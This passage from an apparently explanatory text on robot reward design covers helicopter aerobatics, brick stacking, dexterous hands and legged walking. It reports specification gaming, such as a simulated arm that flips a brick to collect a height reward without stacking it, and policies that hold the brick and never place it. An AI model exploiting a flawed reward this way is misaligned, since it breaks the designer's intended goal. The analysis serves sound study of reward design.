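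More varied demonstrations can narrow down the reward itself. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied experts who act partly at random, so that how often they choose each action shows how much better it is than the others. They proved that such an expert's reward can be determined up to a constant from behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. In the driving example, this would mean watching the driver when the right lane is closed. Later researchers applied similar reasoning to hand-written rewards, treating them as evidence of what a designer intended.

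For the helicopter, the ambiguity mattered less than safety. In their 2006 work, Abbeel and colleagues ran the algorithm on a pilot's recorded flight, but the weights it produced along the way were "often unsafe to fly". The algorithm's guarantee covers the policies collected by the end, but any earlier one may be terrible. So the researchers kept the principle and adjusted the weights by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and raising or lowering the weights of the features that differed most.

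For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour choosing reward weights by hand until the helicopter could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated, unlike in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty on control changes. The resulting weights also worked for rolls. The researchers were still revising the reward by hand, but they could tell which term to change from the pilot's recording.

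### One intended path from several imperfect flights

The reward also needs a target path. The researchers wrote one by hand for the first flips and rolls, but this failed for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs with its tail towards the ground and swings quickly back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Tilt, thrust and movement affect one another so strongly that nobody on the team could write a path the helicopter could fly.

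A pilot can demonstrate the manoeuvre, but never perfectly. Averaging several attempts doesn't fix this, because the pilot flies each at a slightly different pace. If one flip is half a turn ahead of another, one helicopter is upright while the other is upside down, and their average is lying on its side. An averaged path may also require physically impossible movements.

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, instead treated each flight as a distorted copy of a single path the pilot intended. Their algorithm roughly aligns the flights in time, estimates the path most likely to have produced them all, and realigns each flight to that path. It repeats the last two steps until the estimated path stops changing significantly.

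The estimate accounts for several kinds of error. Each flight could drift slowly from its proper position, so the algorithm estimated the drift separately and removed it. The path had to obey the dynamics model, which had errors of one to two times the acceleration of gravity in violent manoeuvres. Where all the flights departed from the model in the same way, the algorithm corrected the model. The researchers could also add the kind of advice an instructor gives a student, such as that a flip should stay in one place or that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The loops in the estimated path were rounder than any the pilot had flown, although the researchers had given no advice about roundness.

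*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the finished procedure. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so flights. The reward penalized departures from the estimated path, as later rewards for humanoids penalized departures from recorded human motion. The weights on these penalties now mattered much less, and a "fairly wide range" of reward functions worked. The researchers think this is because the helicopter could very nearly fly the target path. When a path is impossible to fly, the weights determine whether the policy gives up accuracy in position, speed or orientation, but when the policy can follow the path closely, all the penalties can be small at once.

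### The manoeuvres compared with the pilot's

In 2006 the helicopter flew repeated flips and rolls. It also flew *funnels*, which are fast sideways circles with the body tilted steeply and the nose or tail pointing at the centre. Over twelve circuits of a tail-in funnel, its root-mean-square position error was 1.5 metres. Abbeel and colleagues estimated that an expert could fly this accurately for one or two circuits at most. The flips and rolls, which used hand-written paths, were reliable but only at a novice's level.

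With the estimated paths, the spread in the helicopter's position during repeated rolls on the spot fell from about 4.6 metres to 2.3. Coates and colleagues had also switched to a separate, more accurate model for each part of the manoeuvre, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the paths. The tic-toc gives clearer evidence that the demonstrations helped, because hand-written paths had failed repeatedly and the helicopter flew the estimated one successfully at the first attempt.

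The helicopter also flew a complete airshow of loops, stall turns, rolls, flips and other manoeuvres without pausing between them. The position error was 3.29 metres on the first attempt and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model. These figures measure how well the helicopter followed the estimated path, which the pilot, Garett Oku, had never seen, so they can't be used to compare its flying with his. But Oku agreed that the computer had flown better than he had in his demonstrations. By 2010 the team could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

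The pilot's best path was not always the best one for the computer. In an *autorotation* landing, the engine no longer drives the rotor, and the air rushing past the descending helicopter keeps the blades turning. The helicopter then uses the energy stored in the blades to land softly. Oku preferred to come in fast and convert that forward speed into rotor speed just above the ground, which requires judging height well. The computer measured height less accurately than he did but rotor speed more accurately, and it could land more safely with less forward speed. Abbeel and colleagues therefore slowed down the pilot's best landing for the computer to follow. The helicopter landed this way 25 times without damage.

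In the *chaos*, often considered the hardest manoeuvre, the helicopter flips over and over while spinning about its vertical axis at more than 300 degrees per second, too fast for the existing method. The researchers used the path from ordinary flips instead of a demonstration of the chaos. They removed the spin from both the model and the reward, and set it separately to a constant 320 degrees per second. The reward then depended only on the motion of the rotor disc, whichever way the nose was pointing.

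## Stacking one brick on another

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The arm achieves nothing until it has reached the first brick, grasped it and placed it, and it has no path to follow, unlike a helicopter that earns reward at every moment for how closely it follows a pilot's path.

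The arm had six joints and three fingers, and the policy set the speed of all nine 20 times a second. An attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and began with both bricks loose on the table. The simulator gave the policy each brick's exact position and its distance from the point where the fingertips meet. The policy could have worked out those distances from the other readings, but without them it needed two to three times as much practice.

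### A reward that rises in stages

The sparse reward was 1 for every step in which the first brick sat on the second, and 0 otherwise. The arm could learn either half of the task from sparse rewards, lifting a brick from the table or stacking one already in its hand. It could not learn the whole task from them, because random movement almost never led to a grasp followed by a stack.

Popov and colleagues therefore designed a *composite reward*. Unlike the cube reward, which adds its terms together, it pays only for the most advanced stage the arm has reached:

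| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Fingers at the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25, rising to 0.5 near its place on the second brick |
| First brick on the second | 1 |

Two of these amounts vary smoothly with distance. While the arm carries the brick, for example, the reward is

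r = 0.25 + 0.25·(1 − tanh²(w·d))

where d is the distance left to the target and w is a constant. The researchers compared this full version with three simpler ones, training ten policies with each.

| Version | What it rewards | What the arm learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Stack (1) | Nothing |
| Grasp | Grasp (0.25), stack (1) | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | Reach (0.125), grasp (0.25), stack (1) | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
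| Full composite | All three, plus the two smooth distance terms | The whole task |

With the reach-and-grasp version, an arm holding the brick received the same reward wherever it moved, so it had no guidance towards the second brick. The full version added that guidance, and the arm learned to stack within 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours of practice on 16 robots. In 1,000 tests from random starting positions, the trained policy succeeded 95.5% of the time.

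The learning algorithm also mattered. The original version updated the neural networks once per step, and after a million steps it had made no progress on stacking a brick that started in the robot's hand. With the same reward but 40 updates per step, the first policies succeeded after about 200,000 steps.

### Three failures

Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures while designing the reward. They give the causes but no repairs.

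Sometimes the arm picked up the brick with a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. This happened because the reaching and grasping terms give full reward for any grip that lifts the brick off the table, even if the fingers are in the way when the arm puts it down.

Sometimes the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it. The grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so trying to stack the brick meant giving up a guaranteed reward for one the arm might not get.

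In the best-known failure, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it. The grasping term was meant to detect a lifted brick by its height, but according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), it measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raised this face without lifting the brick. In the post's comments, a reader asked why the arm didn't place the upturned brick on the other one, which would have raised the face even higher. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so flipping the brick was the easier way to collect it.

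Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the goal, in which the brick's top face must be above its bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm. But if the rewards had the published values at the time, a flipped brick earned 0.25 per step and a stacked one earned 1, so stacking was still the best policy. The faulty measurement had created a smaller reward that was easier to get, and the arm learned to collect that one instead, much like the arm that hovers beside a cube.

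### When letting go is worth the risk

An arm might hold on to the brick because trying to stack it can earn less reward on average. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. If it tries to stack the brick, it spends five steps lowering and releasing it without reward. If the attempt succeeds, the arm then earns 1 for each of the remaining 95 steps, and we assume that failure gives no reward. With a probability of success p, the attempt earns 95p on average, which is more than 25 only if p is above about 26%.

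Adding the smooth term raises that threshold to 53%. An arm that holds the brick close to its target now earns almost 0.5 a step, or 50 in total, so letting go earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 53% of the time. A half-trained policy that succeeds in 40% of its attempts would now do better to hold on, although it would have done better to let go under the first reward. The smooth term still helped Popov and colleagues overall, probably because an arm that has brought the brick to the right place is more likely to succeed.

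In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) added a separate reward for letting go. They trained arms at DeepMind to stack awkwardly shaped objects, using a reward with five stages. The arm receives up to 0.6 per step for holding the object at its target, 0.8 for getting it into the stacked position, and up to 1 for moving the gripper away while the object stays there. The arm no longer passes through a stretch without reward, because it receives the 0.8 before it opens its fingers. By the same arithmetic as before, but with 0.8 per step during the release, letting go increases the expected reward only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, though an object already in position should often stay there.

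Lee and colleagues used no human demonstrations in training. On real robots, their policy stacked the objects in 67.9% of attempts, and further training on recordings of the robots' own attempts raised this to 81.6%. People controlling the simulated arm with game pads succeeded in 46.6% of attempts.

### Starting partway through the task

Popov and colleagues also changed where the attempts began. Suppose that a robot moving at random grasps the brick in one attempt out of 100, then carries it to the other brick one time in 100, then places it correctly one time in 10. It would earn the sparse reward in one attempt out of 100,000 from the usual start, but in one out of 10 if it began with the brick already held above its target. Once the policy can finish from there, it can also learn from slightly earlier starts, because they lead to states from which it already succeeds.

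In the simpler of two experiments, some attempts began with one brick in the arm's hand and the rest with both bricks on the table. This improved learning with all three shaped rewards, and some policies now learned the whole task with only the grasp and stack rewards. Learning still failed with the sparse reward. The arm could practise placing the brick, but no attempts began between an empty hand and a secure grip.

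The other experiment supplied those intermediate states. A previously trained controller performed the task for a random number of steps, and the learner took over from there. With these starts, the sparse reward was sufficient. All the policies learned to stack reliably within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. They also stacked reliably from the usual start.

This removes the need for shaping terms and their loopholes, but it requires something that can already do the task. Here that was a trained controller, so the experiment does not show how a robot could learn without one. Popov and colleagues point out that a person could supply the states instead. The learner needs only the positions in the demonstration, not the motor commands, so the person doesn't have to control the robot the way the policy does.

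### Human demonstrations and taller towers

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) used human demonstrations to build towers of up to six blocks in simulation. A person wearing a virtual reality headset recorded 100 demonstrations. The researchers threw out more than half of the recordings they made because the person had knocked over the tower when releasing a block.

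The learner kept the demonstrations alongside its own experience and used them in two further ways. One was an extra cloning term, which penalized the policy for departing from the person's actions:

L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², counted only where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

Here a is the person's action in state s, π(s) is the policy's action, and Q is the learner's estimate of each action's value. The condition removes the penalty when the learner estimates that its own action is at least as good as the person's, so it can improve on an imperfect teacher. In one version of the method, the researchers also started some attempts from states in the demonstrations.

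The reward for the shorter towers depended only on whether every block was in place. For the taller ones, the researchers also tried a reward that rose by 1 for each block in place. For comparison, they trained without demonstrations using *hindsight experience replay*, which also stores each failed attempt as if the block's final position had been the goal.

| Blocks | Reward | Without demonstrations | Cloning alone | Combined method | Combined, with demonstrated starts |
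|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whole tower | 0% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | Whole tower | 0% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | Whole tower | not tested | not tested | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Per block | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Per block | not tested | not tested | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Per block | not tested | not tested | 4% | 32% |

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations failed, again because chance grasps were rare. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. The cloned policy started out well, but the Q-values had not been trained, so the first updates based on them destroyed what the policy had learned. The combined method avoided this by using the demonstrations throughout training.

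Starting training episodes from demonstrated states helped most with the tallest towers but made shorter ones less reliable. Nair and colleagues suggest that this gives the learner too much practice at the late stages of the task and inflates its Q-values. The figures for four and five blocks come from only two training runs per method, and those for six blocks from one.

Without the cloning term, the learner added one block to the tower and stopped, although it had access to demonstrations of the complete task. Nair and colleagues attribute this to the risk of knocking over blocks already in place. With k blocks in place, the per-block reward is k − 1 a step. Placing another raises it to k, while toppling everything but the bottom block reduces it to zero. If we ignore the time an attempt takes, trying to add a block increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is above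 (k − 1)/k. That threshold is 50% for the third block, 67% for the fourth and 80% for the sixth, so the incentive to stop grows with the tower. The cloning term pushed the policy to keep stacking despite this incentive.

Demonstrations later turned out not to be essential for this task. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) solved a similar set of stacking tasks with sparse rewards and no demonstrations.

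### Choosing better starting states

Starting partway through a task remains useful. *DemoStart* (Bauza, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined this approach with a sparse reward and 2 to 60 human demonstrations per task, recorded in simulation, to train an arm with a three-fingered hand. The software tests possible starting states, from harder to easier, by running the current policy four times from each. It trains only from states where some attempts succeed and others fail, since the policy has little to learn where it always succeeds or always fails.

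Some of the demonstrations could show only part of the task. To teach the hand to insert a plug, the researchers combined 12 recordings of insertion with 8 of someone only turning the plug upright. Policies succeeded more than 98% of the time in simulation. On a real robot, they lifted the plug in 97% of attempts and inserted it in 64%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same sparse reward had failed at both tasks even in simulation.

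*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a program that generates the starting states. In some states the gripper is away from the object, in some it is touching or holding the object, and in others the object is near its goal. The program doesn't specify how to get from one state to another.

The same reward worked for six simulated tasks, including stacking cubes. It gives 1 for success and at most 0.1 each for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal, minus penalties for rough or unsafe movement. Keeping the rewards for partial progress small reduces the incentive to stop there. Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to the weights made little difference and that the variety of starting states mattered most. Their method clearly outperformed three others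 that each had 100 demonstrations.

Success rates on real robots varied more between tasks. Policies that worked from camera images and had learned from 80,000 simulated recordings inserted a peg in 85% of attempts, screwed in a table leg in 56% and fitted a drawer in 15%. Policies cloned from 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on each task, but they had far fewer examples to learn from.

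### Building with real bricks

Popov and colleagues counted a brick as stacked if it was in the right position relative to the other. Real Duplo bricks also have to be pressed together until they grip. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *BrickSim* that standard simulators, including the one Popov and colleagues used, do not reproduce this grip. In one comparison, a structure that stood firmly in reality gradually collapsed in simulation. Their own simulator models the connections between bricks. In 250 real cases, it correctly predicted whether the structure would stand 97.2% of the time.

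Some recent systems avoid the problem by learning from demonstrations on real robots, without a reward function. *BrickCraft* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an arm on 865 demonstrations of placing Duplo bricks. Planning software works out the order of assembly and highlights the relevant bricks in the camera image, and the learned policy places them. It succeeded in 86.25% of 240 single-brick trials, about as often on new structures as on familiar ones.

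This arm sometimes let go too soon, the opposite of the failure seen in Popov's. When the researchers removed its force readings, success fell from 90% to 67.5%, partly because it released bricks before pressing them in properly. Longer builds failed more often in the tests, and Yu and colleagues suspect that poorly connected bricks made later placements harder. Even if placements didn't affect each other, an arm that succeeded at 86.25% of them would complete ten in a row only 23% of the time.

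Other results show a similar pattern. In *Fabrica* (2025), a policy trained by reinforcement learning corrected small position errors that made a robot following a fixed plan fail, and it got much further when allowed to retry. The policy in *Learning to Build* (2026) chooses where to put each block without a predefined plan, and it completed 80% of its tasks on a real robot. In *WorkBenchMark* (2026), a system with separate planning and control completed 90% of real Lego assembly tasks at each of the two easier levels and 70% at the next. In simulation, the performance of general-purpose robot models, which turn images and written instructions directly into movements, fell faster as the structures became more complex.

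Taking bricks apart is also hard to learn from ordinary demonstrations. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), a policy trained on standard recordings kept regrasping a Lego structure without separating it, while one trained on more exploratory recordings pulled the bricks apart and sorted them.

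## A five-fingered hand with and without human demonstrations

The arm that stacked bricks had nine motors. A humanlike hand has more than twice as many, and each finger movement can make or break contact with the object. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand with 24 joints: four in each of three fingers, five each in the thumb and little finger, and two in the wrist. Its tasks were to move a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given orientation, unlatch and open a door, and pick up a hammer and drive in a nail.

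The researchers first trained the hand without demonstrations. With a sparse reward, random movements never completed the ball, door or hammer task, so the hand learned nothing. The pen task was the exception, probably because the pen starts in the hand, where random finger movements sometimes turn it far enough. The researchers then carefully designed shaping rewards for each task. With these, an algorithm called natural policy gradient learned all four tasks, while DDPG, another widely used algorithm, failed even after considerable tuning.

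The successful policies still moved strangely. They gripped the hammer awkwardly, twisted the wrist to unlatch the door, and picked up the ball with a finger position that the researchers call "socially unacceptable". They were also brittle. A policy trained to move one ball failed when the ball's mass or size changed.

Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the way they had put their own knowledge into the reward. People have reliable strategies for picking things up, but find it hard to turn them into a formula. For example, a reward can include one term for approaching the ball and another for raising it, but the hand can satisfy both with a grip that barely holds that particular ball. It is much less obvious how to write a term for a grip that would survive a small slip.

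### Adding demonstrations to the policy gradient

Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), uses the sparse reward again and draws the strategy from recorded human demonstrations. For the ball, door and hammer tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset completed each task successfully 25 times in the simulator. The researchers added small random errors to the hand's movements so the recordings would also include states slightly off the person's intended path.

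The researchers collected the pen demonstrations from a policy they had trained at length with a shaped reward, rather than from a person. People can't feel a virtual pen, which made the task hard for them to demonstrate.

DAPG starts with behaviour cloning. The cloned policies usually failed by themselves. The one for the hammer task could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy in rounds of 200 attempts, each two seconds long. After each round, the algorithm computes a direction in which to adjust the neural network:

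g = Σ_own ∇ln π(a|s)·A(s, a) + Σ_demo ∇ln π(a|s)·w

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make this action more likely. The first sum covers the policy's own attempts. The *advantage* A(s, a) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, so better actions become more likely and worse ones less likely. The second sum covers the demonstrations and makes the recorded actions more likely, with weight w.

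The second sum keeps the demonstrations available throughout training. Demonstrations of the swing do little to improve a policy that cannot yet hold the hammer. If training used them only at the start, the policy could have lost what it had learned about swinging by the time it could grip properly.

The weight shrinks as training goes on:

w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × A_max

where k is the number of rounds completed and A_max is the highest advantage among the policy's own recent actions. Ideally, each recorded action would have its own advantage as its weight, but measuring that would take extra attempts, so the researchers used this approximation. The weight decays because the recorded actions are at first at least as good as the policy's. Once the policy performs about as well as the demonstrator, continuing to pull it towards the recordings could hold it back. The factor 0.95ᵏ halves about every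 14 rounds and is down to 0.07 after 52, when the hand could move the ball in 90% of attempts. The cloning term that Nair and colleagues used for block stacking depended on the state instead of the round.

### Hours of practice and changes to the ball

The researchers measured how much practice the hand needed to succeed in 90% of attempts:

| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | Speed-up |
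|---|---|---|---|
| Move the ball | 5.77 hours | 98 hours | 17 times |
| Hammer the nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | 8 times |
| Open the door | 4.67 hours | 16.2 hours | 3.5 times |
| Turn the pen | 3.33 hours | 96 hours | 29 times |

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that the ball task became almost 30 times faster to learn, but by their own figures it was 17 times faster. Only the pen task had a speedup close to 30, and its 3.33 hours don't include the time spent training the policy that supplied the demonstrations. The pen task took 322 hours with the sparse reward and no demonstrations. DAPG also learned much faster than DDPGfD, an earlier method that adds demonstrations to DDPG.

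With demonstrations, the hand moved more like a person's and coped much better with changes in the ball's mass and size. The researchers think this is because human strategies are robust. The experiment can't confirm this, since the two policies had different rewards and training data, and the shaped reward may have favoured a fragile grip. When the ball's mass and size also varied during training, DAPG still learned, and its policy became more robust. Without demonstrations, the hand had not learned to handle the varied balls after about as long as it had needed to master a single ball.

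*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) found limits to this robustness in independent tests. A DAPG policy trained only in a small area succeeded more than 95% of the time there, but only 69% across the full half-metre workspace.

 It took more than 200 rounds of practice in the full workspace, instead of 100, to get above 95% there.

In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tried DAPG on a real three-fingered hand that cost less than $2,500 to build. They guided its fingers by hand to record 20 demonstrations per task. Turning a valve halfway round took 3.0 hours to learn with demonstrations and 7.4 without, and flipping a box took 1.5 hours instead of 4.1. The hand could learn without demonstrations because the reward rose steadily as the valve or box approached its target angle. The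 valve policy trained with demonstrations coped better with new starting positions, but worse with noise in its sensor readings and commands.

### OpenAI's hand and randomised simulation

In 2018 OpenAI trained a physical hand, also with 24 joints, without any demonstrations. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) introduced the system as Dactyl. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, describe its task, which was to turn a block on its palm to one requested orientation after another. The reward for each step was

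r = d_t − d_{t+1}

plus 5 for reaching the goal and minus 20 for dropping the block. Here d is the angle, in radians, between the block's orientation and the requested one. Like the corrected bicycle reward, this pays only for net progress. Turning the block through 2 radians to its goal earns 7 in total, and a drop cancels almost three such goals.

No term in the reward describes how the fingers should move. The reward could be this short partly because the block starts on the palm, where many finger movements change its angle. In Rajeswaran's task, the hand had to reach and grasp the ball before it could make any progress towards the target.

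The policy trained entirely in simulation, and the simulator was only a rough copy of the real hand. The researchers therefore used *domain randomisation*, which changes the simulated physics from one attempt to the next. The block's size varied by up to 5%, friction by 30% and masses by 50%, while damping in the joints ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its usual value. The software also delayed commands, hid fingertip positions from the policy and pushed the block at random. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the conditions of each attempt. Five seconds into an attempt, the researchers could tell with 80% accuracy from this memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

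Randomisation made learning much slower. The hand needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task in a fixed simulation, and about 100 years to perform equally well in the randomised one. Simulating those 100 years took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics cards.

The researchers then tested several policies on the real hand, ten times each, stopping a test after 50 goals in a row:

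| Training | Median goals reached in a row |
|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 |
| Fixed physics, other randomisations kept | 2 |
| No randomisations | 0 |
| All randomisations, policy without memory | 3.5 |

Varied practice replaced recorded human movement, but people still supplied other knowledge. The researchers fitted 264 simulator settings to recordings of the real hand, and decided what to randomise and by how much. The hand learned several human grasps without demonstrations, including the fingertip pinch. For precise grips it tended to use its little finger, where a person would use the index or middle finger, because that finger has an extra joint on the robot.

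Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, kept the same reward and automated the choice of ranges. Training starts in a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. The software repeatedly sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. Over several months, the hand accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

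Standard puzzle software computed the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. A full scramble required 43 successful moves, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. In ten trials, the best policy got through half the sequence 60% of the time and all of it 20% of the time, which corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per move. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence. A policy trained for two weeks with the manually chosen ranges from 2018 averaged 1.8 moves.

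Researchers still train hands this way, sometimes with rewards written by language models, as for pen spinning. *SimToolReal* (2026) used simulation to train tool use because teleoperated demonstrations are hard to collect. Its single policy performed 24 real-world tasks with hammers, markers and other tools, without training on those objects or tasks.

### Human data on physical hands

Recent projects that do use human data often record people's own hands, on video or with gloves. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict wrist and finger movements from 20,854 hours of first-person video, then trained it further on teleoperated demonstrations of tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe, usually 100 per task. The full method also includes a short stage in between that uses matched recordings of people and the robot doing similar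 tasks. On a robot with 22-joint hands, the full method raised the average success rate by 54% compared with training on the teleoperated demonstrations alone.

The robot trained without videos still learned from people through teleoperation, so this comparison measures the value of additional human data. The average score for completing a task, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. When Zheng and colleagues trained the model to predict only wrist movements, not finger movements, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

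*Motus2* (2026) reports an even larger difference on five tasks, including screwing in a light bulb. After the same final training on the target robot, a model that had not learned from videos of people failed every time, while a model that had learned from them succeeded 51% of the time. Adding an intermediate stage of training on robot data raised the success rate to 84%.

Video does not record how hard a person presses, and teleoperators get little sense of touch, which also ruled out human demonstrations of the pen task. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used gloves that measure fingertip pressure. They combined 1,000 human recordings per task with 150 teleoperated ones, and their robot succeeded in 70% of attempts at tasks such as turning a single page, compared with 29% for the strongest rival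 method that used both vision and touch. In *TouchBridge* (2026), policies trained on 60 converted recordings of human hands per task succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on 60 teleoperated ones. The human recordings were much faster to collect.

Human recordings can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) uses the object's path in a single recording to define a dense reward, and the hand's position just before it touches the object as the starting point. The robot then finds finger movements that suit its own hand. In *DexMachina* (2025), virtual controllers help move the object at first, while the policy learns to imitate the person, and then fade away, much as DAPG's demonstration term does.

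This approach depends on accurate recordings. *WinDEX* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to hand movements reconstructed by three programs. The average success rate in simulation was 61% with its own program and 8% and 17% with the other two. Reinforcement learning can also repair recordings. In *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026), a policy trained to correct them raised their success rate in simulation from 7.3% to 59.3%. Using the full method, physical robot hands then performed four two-handed tasks without any training data from real robots.

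*HANDFUL* (2026) tested reinforcement learning against a policy trained on 30 teleoperated demonstrations per task. Reinforcement learning did better on four of five tasks, but the training data differed too much to compare the two methods directly. Reinforcement learning also found useful grasps that the demonstrations lacked. The teleoperators rarely used the robot's palm, probably because of the control equipment, and they favoured the index finger for the second part of each task.

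*EigenDEXplore* (2026) tested this on a simulated cube-turning task. A hand restricted to combinations of human postures performed poorly. The hand did best when human postures guided its exploration but the policy could still move every joint independently.

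## Four-legged walking and rewards with a dozen terms

A robot learning to walk rarely has the problem with sparse rewards that the brick-stacking arm had, because almost any leg movement changes its speed a little. But it can reach the same speed with many gaits, such as shuffling, bouncing or vibrating its legs, and some of these would wreck the motors. Engineers add reward terms to rule those gaits out. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) count 6 to 14 terms in each of five earlier rewards for four-legged robots, and write that tuning the weights often takes several months.

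Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a reward of eight terms to train ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog with three motors in each leg. They trained the policies in simulation and copied them onto the real robot, which ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with a previous record of 1.2. When following random commands, it also used less torque than the best existing controller, averaging 8.23 newton-metres instead of 11.7. They estimate that an expert needs about two days to design and tune such a reward.

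### A nine-term reward

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles with this reward:

| Term | Formula | Weight | Fault it should suppress | Reason the researchers give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−‖v*_xy − v_xy‖²/0.25) | 1 | Ignoring the commanded speed | To follow commands |
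| Turning rate | exp(−(ω*_z − ω_z)²/0.25) | 0.5 | Ignoring the commanded turn | To follow commands |
| Vertical speed | −v_z² | 4 | Bouncing | To avoid unwanted body movement |
| Roll and pitch rates | −‖ω_xy‖² | 0.05 | Rocking | To avoid unwanted body movement |
| Joint motion | −‖q̈‖² − ‖q̇‖² | 0.001 | Flailing legs | Smoother, more natural motion |
| Joint torque | −‖τ‖² | 0.00002 | Overheating motors | Smoother, more natural motion |
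| Action rate | −‖q̇*‖² | 0.25 | Jerky commands | Smoother, more natural motion |
| Collisions | −n | 0.001 | Hitting knees and shins | Smoother, more natural motion |
| Foot air time | Σ(t_air − 0.5) | 2 | Shuffling | Longer steps, which look better |

The body's velocity is v, its turning rate is ω, the joint angles are q, the torques are τ, the number of collisions is n, and t_air is the number of seconds a foot spends in the air. An asterisk marks a commanded value, and a dot marks a rate of change. The researchers also multiply every weight by the length of a time step, which doesn't affect the balance between terms.

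The penalty on vertical speed is strict: moving up or down at half a metre per second subtracts 4 × 0.5² = 1, as much as perfect speed tracking adds. The air-time term rewards steps that keep a foot up for longer than half a second and penalizes shorter ones, which discourages quick shuffling. The torque penalty fits the explanation about heat, since the heat in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of the torque, but Rudin and colleagues mention only smoothness. A collision subtracts a thousandth of the reward for perfect speed tracking, so at this weight the term can do little more than decide between behaviours with nearly equal rewards. The attempt ends if the robot's body hits the ground.

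The published weights on acceleration and action rate make sense only if both are measured per control step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second. If all twelve joints swung 0.3 radians either way twice a second, measuring acceleration per second would make its penalty about 13, far more than the reward the robot could get for speed.

None of the reward's nine terms prescribes a gait, but the robot always learned to trot. Some policies dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so Rudin and colleagues retuned the reward weights until they had a policy suitable for the real robot. The same reward worked unchanged for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. They reduced the torque penalty for a robot a quarter as heavy. A two-legged robot needed a tenth term that rewarded standing on one foot.

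### Why standing still can pay best

Suppose the command is to walk forward at 1 metre per second. A robot standing still has an error of 1, so the speed term equals exp(−1/0.25), or about 0.02. Walking at 0.8 metres per second reduces the error to 0.2 and raises the term to exp(−0.04/0.25), or about 0.85.

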